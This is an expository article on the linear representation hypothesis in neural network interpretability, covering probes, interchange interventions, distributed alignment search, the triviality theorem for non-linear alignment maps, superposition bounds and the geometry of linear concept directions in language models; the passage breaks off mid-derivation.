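# The linear representation hypothesis and the case for linear maps in neural network interpretability

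## Linear representations and how researchers look for them

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of their activation space. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The activation space of a layer is the space of all the vectors the layer could compute. The hypothesis matters most in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because researchers there usually look for features with linear maps and cite the hypothesis as their reason.

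The idea is older than its name in machine learning. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) traces it to work from 2013 on word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, and to a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio. That study found that linear classifiers could pick out features such as the presence of a cat more easily in deeper layers of vision models. The name itself goes back to 1976, when psychologists used it for the idea that people place numbers along a mental line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers that used the name in 2022, the year Elhage and colleagues popularised it for neural networks, and 447 in 2025.

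### Directions and subspaces

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of d numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activations, or hidden state, and written h. In BERT-base, an early language model, d is 768. Each input's h can be pictured as a point in a space with d dimensions, and the hypothesis concerns how these points are arranged.

Take a direction, which is a vector v of length 1. To read a feature off along v, a researcher projects the activations onto it:

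score = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

For a yes-or-no feature, a score above some threshold counts as yes. To change the feature, the researcher adds a multiple of the same vector:

h′ = h + αv

Because v has length 1, the score rises by exactly α, while the score along any direction at right angles to v doesn't change. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the embedding of *king* gives a vector close to the embedding of *queen*, and adding the same vector to *man* gives one close to *woman*. Researchers call it steering when they add a vector to a language model's activations as it runs to change its output.

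Some features take more than one number to describe, so researchers look for them in a linear subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. Reading a feature from a subspace can therefore return several coordinates. The same finding can count for or against the hypothesis depending on whether the hypothesis is defined in terms of single directions or subspaces. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle fits inside a plane, so a linear map can extract its two coordinates, but no single direction puts the seven days in order. Lee and colleagues list this result as a counterexample to the hypothesis, while Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe it as a case of linear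 features with more than one dimension.

### What the hypothesis claims

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that the usual one-line statement of the hypothesis can mean either that networks linearly represent all the features they use (the strong version) or that they linearly represent some of them (the weak version). Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, since finding many linear features gives little evidence about the features nobody has found.

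One clear case of a feature that a network uses and encodes non-linearly would refute the strong version, but no such case can refute the weak version, which claims only that some features are encoded linearly. For that reason, Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version deserves to be called a hypothesis, and they ask researchers to state instead which model, layer, feature and set of inputs they mean. The choice of inputs alone can change the result. For example, vector arithmetic of the king-and-queen kind on GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. If the strong version were true, researchers could use linear tools on any feature in any layer without further argument, whereas the weak version supports using them only where somebody has checked that the encoding is linear.

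The claim that a network "represents" a feature is also ambiguous, and Lee and colleagues split it in two. A feature is linearly readable at a layer with activation vector h if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance over a stated set of inputs. The network uses that representation if intervening on it changes the output as a change in the feature should.

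To test the first claim, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from the activations without changing the network. A probe cannot settle the second claim. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, one that determines the output and one that encodes sentence length, and the next layer gives the second neuron a weight of zero. A probe can predict sentence length perfectly from this layer, even though the network never uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) makes the general point that successfully probing a hidden vector does not guarantee that the vector plays a causal role in the model's behavior.

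Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear decoder can recover the features from that sum. A network can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible. If it packs many features into few neurons, their directions overlap, and a projection onto one direction also picks up contributions from the others. A non-linear decoder can sometimes remove this interference. When at most k of m features are present at a time, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) imply that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough for a non-linear decoder to recover the features.

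### Causal variables and the hierarchical equality task

To show that a network uses a feature, researchers must intervene on the network and compare the result with a prediction from a hypothesised algorithm. The intermediate quantities in that algorithm, whose values affect its output, are called its causal variables.

The hierarchical equality task, borrowed from psychology, has become the standard example. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have used versions of the task to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals, and some researchers held that neural networks would be unable to generalise correctly on it.

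The obvious algorithm has two causal variables. V₁ is whether the first two objects are the same, V₂ is whether the last two are, and the output is True if V₁ = V₂. But other algorithms give the same answers. One computes only V₁ as an intermediate step and does the rest at the end. Another carries forward only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. A network that gets every answer right could be running any of these algorithms, so we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

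Interchange interventions can distinguish an algorithm that stores V₁ from a rival that stores the first object. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, runs the network on the base, and replaces part of its activations with the values they take on the source. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C) and the source is (D, D, E, F). In the first algorithm, the base has V₁ = False and V₂ = True, and the source has V₁ = True and V₂ = False, so the output is False for both. Copying V₁ alone from the source into the base makes both variables True and changes the output to True. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network, at the place where V₁ is supposed to be stored, and lets the later layers finish the computation. If the network stores V₁ there, it should output True, a result that simply carrying over the source's output of False would not produce. In the rival algorithm,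 the swap replaces A with D, but the first pair still differs, so the output stays False.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects in every case. Trained networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When True and False are equally common, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

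### A worked example with two neurons

This requires the researcher to know which part of the activations to replace. It is easy to build a network in which the simplest guess, that each causal variable has its own group of neurons, is wrong.

Let two binary variables, b₁ and b₂, share two neurons as follows:

h = (b₁ + b₂, b₁ − b₂)

Suppose the network outputs 1 when both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise, by checking whether the first neuron exceeds 1.5. The base is b = (0, 1), which gives h = (1, −1), and the source is b = (1, 0), which gives h = (1, 1). Copying b₁ from the source while leaving b₂ alone should give b = (1, 1), for which the network's own activations are (2, 0).

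| Replaced in the base | Resulting h | Values of (b₁, b₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| First neuron | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The coordinate (h₁ + h₂)/2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Swapping the first neuron does nothing, because it has the value 1 for both inputs. Swapping the second neuron changes b₁ but also changes b₂. The last row works because (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals b₁ and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals b₂. In these new coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and converting back to neurons gives (2, 0).

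There are sixteen ways to choose a base and a source. Swapping the first neuron gives the predicted output in twelve of them, as does swapping the second, so each has an IIA of 75%. Swapping the new coordinate works in all sixteen. When an output is usually 0, even a swap that never isolates the variable can get a fairly high score, such as the 75% here.

### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

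The change of coordinates in the last row of the table is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, some of which are assumed to hold a causal variable. (Geiger, Harding and Icard call it a translation.) To intervene through an alignment map φ, the researcher applies φ to the source and base hidden states, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, which is why φ must be invertible. The network then continues from the altered activations.

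When φ is multiplication by an invertible matrix, it is a linear map. A rotation is the special case that preserves lengths and angles. Rotating the axes of the two-neuron example by 45 degrees gives √2·b₁ and −√2·b₂, and swapping the first of these has the same effect as before. If the encoding is instead h = (b₁ + b₂, b₂), the directions that encode b₁ and b₂ are not at right angles, so no rotation can separate the two variables. Reading b₁ then requires computing h₁ − h₂, while changing b₁ requires moving only h₁. The invertible map to (h₁ − h₂, h₂) does separate the variables.

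For a real network nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns them. The researcher first fixes a layer and the number of coordinates that each causal variable may occupy. With R for the rotation and P for the operation that keeps the coordinates of one variable and sets the others to zero, each intervention produces

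h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix. The network finishes its computation from h′, and DAS compares the output with what the algorithm gives after the matching swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the disagreement. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout, so only the coordinates through which the researcher looks at it ever change.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on small three-layer networks that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. For the algorithm with both V₁ and V₂, a learned rotation of the first layer reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search through groups of neurons and 0.73 for the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation. The rotation's score dropped to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. The algorithm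 that stores the first object scored no better than chance in any layer. The rotation's scores are the best of three runs and come from the same interventions that DAS used to train it, so they show how well a rotation can fit those interventions but not how well it would work on new ones.

A perfect score also doesn't prove what the coordinates represent. The same researchers tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as *taxi* and *car*, after training it to judge whether the first sentence entails the second. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. But when they learned a second rotation inside that subspace, the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. BERT had stored the two words' identities separately, and the entailment relation was the researchers'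 description of them. In the equality networks, the same check did not find the first object's identity inside V₁, which is better evidence that those networks had computed sameness itself.

DAS assumes that any causal variable a network represents occupies a linear subspace. The Bau Lab's teaching page *Distributed Alignment Search* names this as the method's working assumption. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an alignment map may be any invertible function. The inventors of DAS noted in 2023 that the method would also be well defined for non-linear maps that are invertible and differentiable, though harder to run efficiently. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues reason that rotations should be enough if the linear representation hypothesis is correct,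 but they worry that building the hypothesis into the theory would rule out real structure. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, almost any network implements any algorithm that solves its task. Researchers therefore have to restrict the map, but they still need a reason to restrict it to linear maps in particular.

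## What happens when any map is allowed

The theorem about unrestricted maps has a forerunner in philosophy. Long before anyone looked for algorithms inside neural networks, philosophers asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Almost any object would implement almost any computation if all it took were a mapping that pairs the object's physical states with the computation's states, so that the two go through matching sequences.

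### Rocks, walls and automata

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argued that by the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program. Putnam had given a more detailed argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996) set out Putnam's argument and then criticised it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

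A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam argued that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so we can give its physical states in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 their own label, from s₁ to s₇. If we group s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as "a" and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as "b", the rock goes through the sequence abababa. This matches the sequence ABABABA of an automaton that alternates between states A and B. We can match a different automaton by grouping the minutes differently.

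Chalmers replied that this construction copies only a single run of the automaton. A real implementation would have to go from state a to state b however it got into a, even if conditions around it had been slightly different. It would also have to follow the automaton's rules for states that never come up during the run. If one of those rules takes the automaton from C to D, the rock needs a physical state that stands for C and that would lead to one standing for D, which Putnam's construction does not ensure.

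These demands are easy to meet. Chalmers proved that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock reliably moves through a series of states, and the dial stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for the automaton's run from one starting state. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run from a state the first run missed, and so on until every state has appeared. To avoid this result, Chalmers used automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the parts must match those among the components. He did not try to exclude "unnatural" groupings of physical states, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural ones. Searle also thought causal requirements could probably block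 the result, although his main objection to computational theories of the brain was different.

Causal abstraction seems to supply what Chalmers asked for, because the algorithm has separate variables and interventions test what would happen if those variables took other values. But an alignment map lets the researcher choose what counts as a part of the network, and if that choice is unlimited, the triviality problem returns. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

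### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one vector of activations from which the rest of the network produces that output.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each causal variable can have one neuron to itself, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
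5. The network solves the task.

If all five hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map with an IIA of 100% on every interchange intervention that the inputs allow.

Most of these assumptions are plausible for language models. The first holds because strings of text are countable. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, satisfy the second with probability 1 when their weights are random. The third can fail because some language models have words in their vocabulary that no activations would make them output, but such words seem rare. The small network for the hierarchical equality task doesn't strictly satisfy the first assumption, because its inputs are lists of real numbers.

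### How the proof works

The two inputs from the earlier interchange intervention example, the base (A, B, C, C) and the source (D, D, E, F), can illustrate the proof. Suppose they are numbers 17 and 42 in the list of all inputs, and the layer has two neurons.

By the second assumption, every input has its own hidden state in this layer. Let φ map the hidden state of input n to the new coordinates (n, n), so the base becomes (17, 17) and the source becomes (42, 42). We can treat the first coordinate as holding V₁, the variable for whether the first two objects are the same, because the number identifies the input and the input determines V₁. V₁ is False for input 17 and True for input 42.

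Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (42, 17). No input has these coordinates, since the two numbers are equal for every input, so we are free to choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for them. The algorithm with V₁ and V₂ predicts True after this swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network output True, so we can choose φ⁻¹ to return those.

φ must do the same for every other swap, and no two swaps can share the same activations, or φ would not be invertible. A very small change to a vector of activations leaves the output unchanged, so uncountably many vectors produce each output. There are only countably many inputs and swaps, so every swap can have its own vector that no input produces.

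The rival algorithm, which stores the first object, predicts False for this swap. A researcher who prefers that algorithm only has to change where the map sends (42, 17), not the network, and likewise for any other swap on which the two algorithms disagree.

The fifth assumption covers the case where the base and source are the same input. Swapping then changes nothing under any invertible map, so the network gives its own answer, which has to be correct. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction in each layer and uses the spare neuron to carry forward a record of the input and any earlier swaps.

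The map in this proof is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, because building it requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and how the rest of the network uses them. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### A variable that the circuit never computes

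Geiger, Harding and Icard give a much smaller example in which a non-linear map makes a missing variable appear. Their circuits use XNOR, a function that returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. One circuit runs the algorithm with V₁ and V₂, here called B₁ and B₂. With inputs A₁ to A₄, it computes

B₁ = A₁ XNOR A₂, B₂ = A₃ XNOR A₄, output = B₁ XNOR B₂

A second circuit has variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ is the same as B₁. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. This circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches.

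However, D₁ and D₂ together determine B₂:

| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ = D₁ | B₂ = D₁ XNOR D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row of D values gives a different row of B values, so the recoding is invertible. Under this recoding, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. No linear map could do the recoding, because B₂ = 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂ contains the product D₁D₂.

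Suppose both pairs match, so that D₁ and D₂ are both 1, and a researcher wants to set B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1. According to the table, both D₁ and D₂ must become 0. If the second pair had not matched, D₂ would have to become 1 instead. So to set B₁ to 0 on any input, the researcher has to replace the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair and returns 1 if its members differ. The intervention produces the right outputs, but it rewrites the step that computes the answer.

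### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The theorem only shows that suitable maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find them. They compared three classes of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they were and looked for groups of them that hold each variable. The linear maps were orthogonal matrices, which are rotations that may also include a reflection. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, or RevNets, which are neural networks whose inputs can be computed exactly from their outputs. A RevNet with more layers, or wider ones, can express more complicated maps.

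The network for the hierarchical equality task had three layers of 16 neurons and got more than 99% of answers right. Each map was trained on 1.28 million interventions, and IIA was measured on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that store equality relations fell sharply by the third layer, much as it had in the original DAS experiments. A researcher who used only these maps would conclude that later layers no longer hold the equality variables in a usable form. With ten-layer RevNets, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so a researcher would see no difference between them.

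More worryingly, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of untrained networks with random weights. This was for the algorithm with both V₁ and V₂, where guessing would give about 50%. These networks had not learned to compare objects, so most of the apparent algorithm must have come from training the map.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task had six objects in three pairs, and the answer was True if the middle pair matched and at least one other pair did too. One algorithm first works out whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. Another first works out whether the middle pair matches, and whether the first or last pair matches. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store one algorithm's variables in their second layer, and trained others to store the other's.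 In that layer, linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for the algorithm each network was trained to use, but only about 75% or 65% for the wrong one. RevNets gave near-perfect IIA for both.

This is better evidence against unrestricted maps than the random networks are, because here one of the two answers was known to be right and the RevNets could not identify it. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because the training had put each variable into its own group of neurons, where a linear map could certainly find it.

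The largest experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana, the indirect object. The hypothesised algorithm has one causal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues intervened on half of the coordinates in a middle layer of models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

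Only the two larger models learned the task, yet RevNets reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They could also align the algorithm with the fully trained versions of the two small models, though less accurately. The 410-million-parameter model began to get answers right at around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer RevNet reached an IIA of nearly 100% at every point tested, including before training started.

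These networks can get a perfect score even though they violate the theorem's fifth assumption, because IIA depends on which interventions a researcher tries. A model that gets a sentence wrong would also fail if that sentence were both base and source, but a test that only pairs different sentences leaves out such cases. For two different sentences, the map can send the swapped coordinates to any activations that produce the right name.

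The test sentences were not in the maps' training data, so the maps had learned more than a list of individual answers. But the training and test sentences used the same names, and on a randomly initialised model the RevNet failed when the test used new names.

### The algorithm that the maps failed to fit

One result appears to contradict the theorem. For the algorithm that stores the first object in the hierarchical equality task, IIA stayed near 50% with every class of map, including RevNets. The theorem assumes that no two inputs share a hidden state, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether any did. They found none among 1.28 million inputs, and none when they repeated the check with ten random seeds.

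More likely, the RevNet was too small. When trained on the full set of 1.28 million interventions, it could not score above 55% even on that training data. When trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them, so it could memorise the required answers for a small set but not for the full one.

The distances between hidden states suggest why this algorithm was much harder than the others. Among the inputs, the closest two that agreed on both V₁ and V₂ were about half as far apart as the closest two that did not. By the third layer, the closest two that agreed were about 45 times closer together than the closest two that did not. The network had moved inputs that differ only in which objects they contain closer together, and a map has to separate them again to recover the first object. RevNets had some success with this algorithm during the first half of the network's training, especially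 in the third layer, but not afterward.

RevNets learned near-perfect maps for two of the three equality algorithms and for the language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore overstate the difficulty when they remark that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly hard to identify and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true only of the first-object algorithm. Training on the language models did take some care, though. On the smallest one, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before it suddenly fell, and Sutter and colleagues found no good map for one of five extra copies of the 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random seeds. They attribute that failure mainly to limited tuning.

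The one algorithm that RevNets could not fit is also the one the network is least likely to be using, which may not be a coincidence. If so, the difficulty of learning a map is some evidence about the network. But it is not reliable evidence, because RevNets easily fitted algorithms to networks that had learned nothing.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they will find whichever algorithm they look for. Between these extremes, more complex maps tend to give higher IIA, and there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a higher score justifies.

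Researchers who train probes had met this problem before. A powerful enough probe can memorise the link between activations and a feature, so its success is weak evidence of how the network encodes that feature. Some proposed checking how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels, and others proposed measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors, but the debate was never settled. Interventions seemed to avoid the problem, but the experiments with RevNets show that a flexible alignment map brings it back.

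Linear maps avoid this kind of triviality because they leave much less freedom. In the proof, every swap gets its own destination, whereas a linear map on 16 neurons consists of 256 numbers that fix the destinations of all the swaps at once. Still, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even rotations can fit spurious features. The theorem also shows only that some restriction on the map is needed, and a limit on the size of the RevNet would be one too. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They suggest that linear maps may be a sensible choice if there is reason to think that the network encodes the features in question linearly, and that otherwise the researcher has to weigh accuracy against complexity.

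### Implementation without explanation

One can also accept the theorem and deny that it is a problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map, however complicated, makes the two match. In their view, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, so that one can say what would happen if things were different and, at least in principle, control the outcome. An unrestricted map makes this possible, because a researcher can use it to set any variable in the algorithm and the network will respond as the algorithm predicts. The control is also modular, in that the researcher can change one variable without changing the others, or change two in either order with the same result.

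They compare the theorem to proofs that any agent that performs well enough must contain some internal structure that makes its behaviour possible. Researchers often present those proofs as good news, because they narrow down what a capable agent could be like inside. One could similarly read the theorem's proof as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm that solves its task.

The map does control the network's output, but it gives a researcher very little they did not already have. The third assumption is that, for every output, some activations produce it, so anyone who can write arbitrary activations into a layer can already get any output. The map only records which activations to write for each swap. Building it requires knowing beforehand what the network does with those activations, so it cannot reveal anything new about the network.

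Geiger, Harding and Icard would not count this against their definition, because they do not claim that every true statement about implementation explains much. On their account, the circuit with D₁ and D₂ does use the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, but the algorithm explains the circuit poorly, which is why many people would feel that the circuit does not really use it. If the aim were only to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more anyone could ask for. But researchers usually observe a small part of a network's behaviour and want to know about the rest, so they need a map that does more than fit the cases they have seen.

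This also avoids the problem that kept Chalmers from excluding unnatural states. He needed an objective way to distinguish natural states from unnatural ones, because whether something has a mind should not depend on who is asking. But the quality of an explanation can depend on what someone wants to use it for, so a researcher can reject an alignment map as useless for prediction without showing that it is unnatural.

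## The view that networks encode their features linearly

Most researchers who use only linear maps justify them more directly than by their usefulness for prediction. They argue that networks encode features as directions or subspaces, and that a linear map is the right tool because it has the same form as the encoding. If they are right, the experiments on random networks seem less worrying, because a RevNet that fits an algorithm to an untrained network relies on a form of encoding that trained networks don't use. This argument justifies linear maps in general only if the strong version of the hypothesis is true, or if researchers have good grounds to expect linearity in each feature and layer they study.

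### Why linear encoding would be cheap to use

Part of the case for linear encoding rests on how a layer works. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* quotes Elhage and colleagues' argument that if the previous layer encodes a feature along a direction, a neuron can pick it out in a single step, because the neuron's weights can point along that direction. A non-linear encoding would require more than one step.

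In the earlier circuit, no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂, even followed by a threshold, can show whether the second pair matches. A network that stored only D₁ and D₂ would therefore need an extra layer to compute this before a later neuron could respond to it.

This reasoning applies to every layer, but it is informal, and Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks favor easy retrieval as largely speculative. It also covers only the features that the next layer uses. A network could keep a feature in some other form until a much later layer uses it. And if a layer stores more features than the next layer has neurons, the next layer can't read them all out individually, as Garg and colleagues point out.

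### How many features fit in a layer

A layer with d neurons can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents far more features than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network uses many nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between them.

Suppose feature i has strength zᵢ, between −1 and 1, and lies along a direction aᵢ of length 1. Projecting the activations onto aᵢ gives

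score for feature i = zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

The second part, the interference, stays below ε if at most k features are present at a time and every overlap aᵢ · aⱼ is smaller than ε/k.

Random directions can meet this condition. Suppose each of m vectors has entries of 1/√d or −1/√d, with each sign chosen by a coin flip. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, which is very unlikely to be far from zero when d is large. Once d exceeds 4k² ln(m)/ε², some choice of vectors is guaranteed to meet the condition for every pair. For a million features, ten present at a time and a permitted error of 0.5, which is small enough to tell present from absent, this comes to about 22,000 neurons. Going from a million features to a trillion would only double this number, while going from ten features present at a time to twenty would quadruple it.

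Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. Linear decoding requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, whereas on the order of k log(m/k) are enough for a non-linear decoder. Their proof uses a table of the overlaps between every feature's probe and every feature's direction. The table's rank (its number of independent rows) can't exceed the number of neurons, d, but a table with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. So if there are too few neurons, every sizeable group of features contains a pair that interfere. A result from graph theory then implies that some probe picks up at least 2k other features. At least k of those push its score in the same direction, and an input with just those k features produces too large an error. The limit still holds if the probe has a bias and an activation function, so it also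 applies to what a single neuron can read.

These bounds show that a layer could hold an enormous number of linearly readable features, which removes an objection to the hypothesis, but they are little evidence that trained layers do. The comparison with non-linear decoding is even slight evidence against linearity. When many features are present at once, a network that used extra layers to decode them would need far fewer neurons to store them, so linear encoding is efficient only if quick readout matters more than saving neurons.

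### Three senses of "linear"

In a talk, Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and described soon giving up on whether it was true in order to work out what it meant. The resulting theory, by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separates three things that researchers had meant by it:

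- **Subspace:** the difference between *queen* and *king* is parallel to the difference between *woman* and *man*, and so on for every such pair.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the concept, such as whether the next word will be male or female.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

It isn't obvious that these go together. Park and colleagues connect them through the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so

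log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

*King* and *queen* are a counterfactual pair, meaning they differ in only one concept. Suppose the differences for all male and female pairs point the same way, along a vector γ_W. Then the log-odds of the female word over the male word are always a positive multiple of λ(x) · γ_W. One direction therefore works as a probe for every pair, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense.

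Steering requires a different vector, u, which is added to λ(x). This changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by u · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so u must have a positive dot product with γ_W. It must also have a dot product of zero with the direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender, which Park and colleagues call causally separable. Language is one such concept, because English and French each have a male and a female word for a monarch. Adding γ_W itself would also change any of these concepts whose directions are not at right angles to it.

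Training does not determine which directions are at right angles. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse, the angles between word vectors can change, but every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles, that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. If this causal inner product of two word directions u and v is uᵀMv for a matrix M, then multiplying a concept's probe γ_W by M gives its steering vector.

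To estimate M, they assume that when a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a causally separable one. Under this assumption, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors is a valid choice for M, but they have no principle for preferring it to other valid choices.

They tested this on LLaMA-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair lined up with it. The held-out pairs lined up much better than random pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish, which they had estimated from single words, also separated French from Spanish passages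 on Wikipedia. Adding a concept's vector could also steer the model. Adding the gender vector with a strength of 0.2 changed the most likely continuation of "Long live the" from *king* to *queen*, and at 0.4 *king* was no longer among the five most likely words.

The angles are weaker evidence. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the estimated inner product, as the theory predicts for separable concepts. But Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and rescaling by the covariance matrix can produce near-right angles by itself. The steering results don't have this problem, since a random vector would not be expected to change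 "king" to "queen".

The method also needs pairs of single words that differ in one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept without such pairs, and adds that one pair can differ in several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to categories without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tested it on more than 900 concepts.

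### How training could produce linear structure

Park and colleagues prove what follows if the differences between paired words are parallel, but they don't prove that training makes them parallel. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain why it would in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model of language, a word is a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of these and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Training adjusts one vector per context and one per word until their dot products give the right probabilities.

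Linearity can arise from the data. Suppose that in each context that leaves gender open, the odds of male against female do not depend on the word's other concepts. The difference between the vectors for *queen* and *king* then has the same dot product with each of these context vectors as the difference between those for *woman* and *man*, so the two differences have the same projection onto the subspace that the context vectors span. This holds exactly if the concepts are independent, but in real text the odds differ between, say, nurses and generals.

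The other route doesn't need matching odds. When a context does fix gender, every word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. The exponential function never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the dot products further apart. For a single pair of words with difference v, and contexts w₁ and w₀ that fix gender as female and male, the relevant part of the training loss is

exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v)

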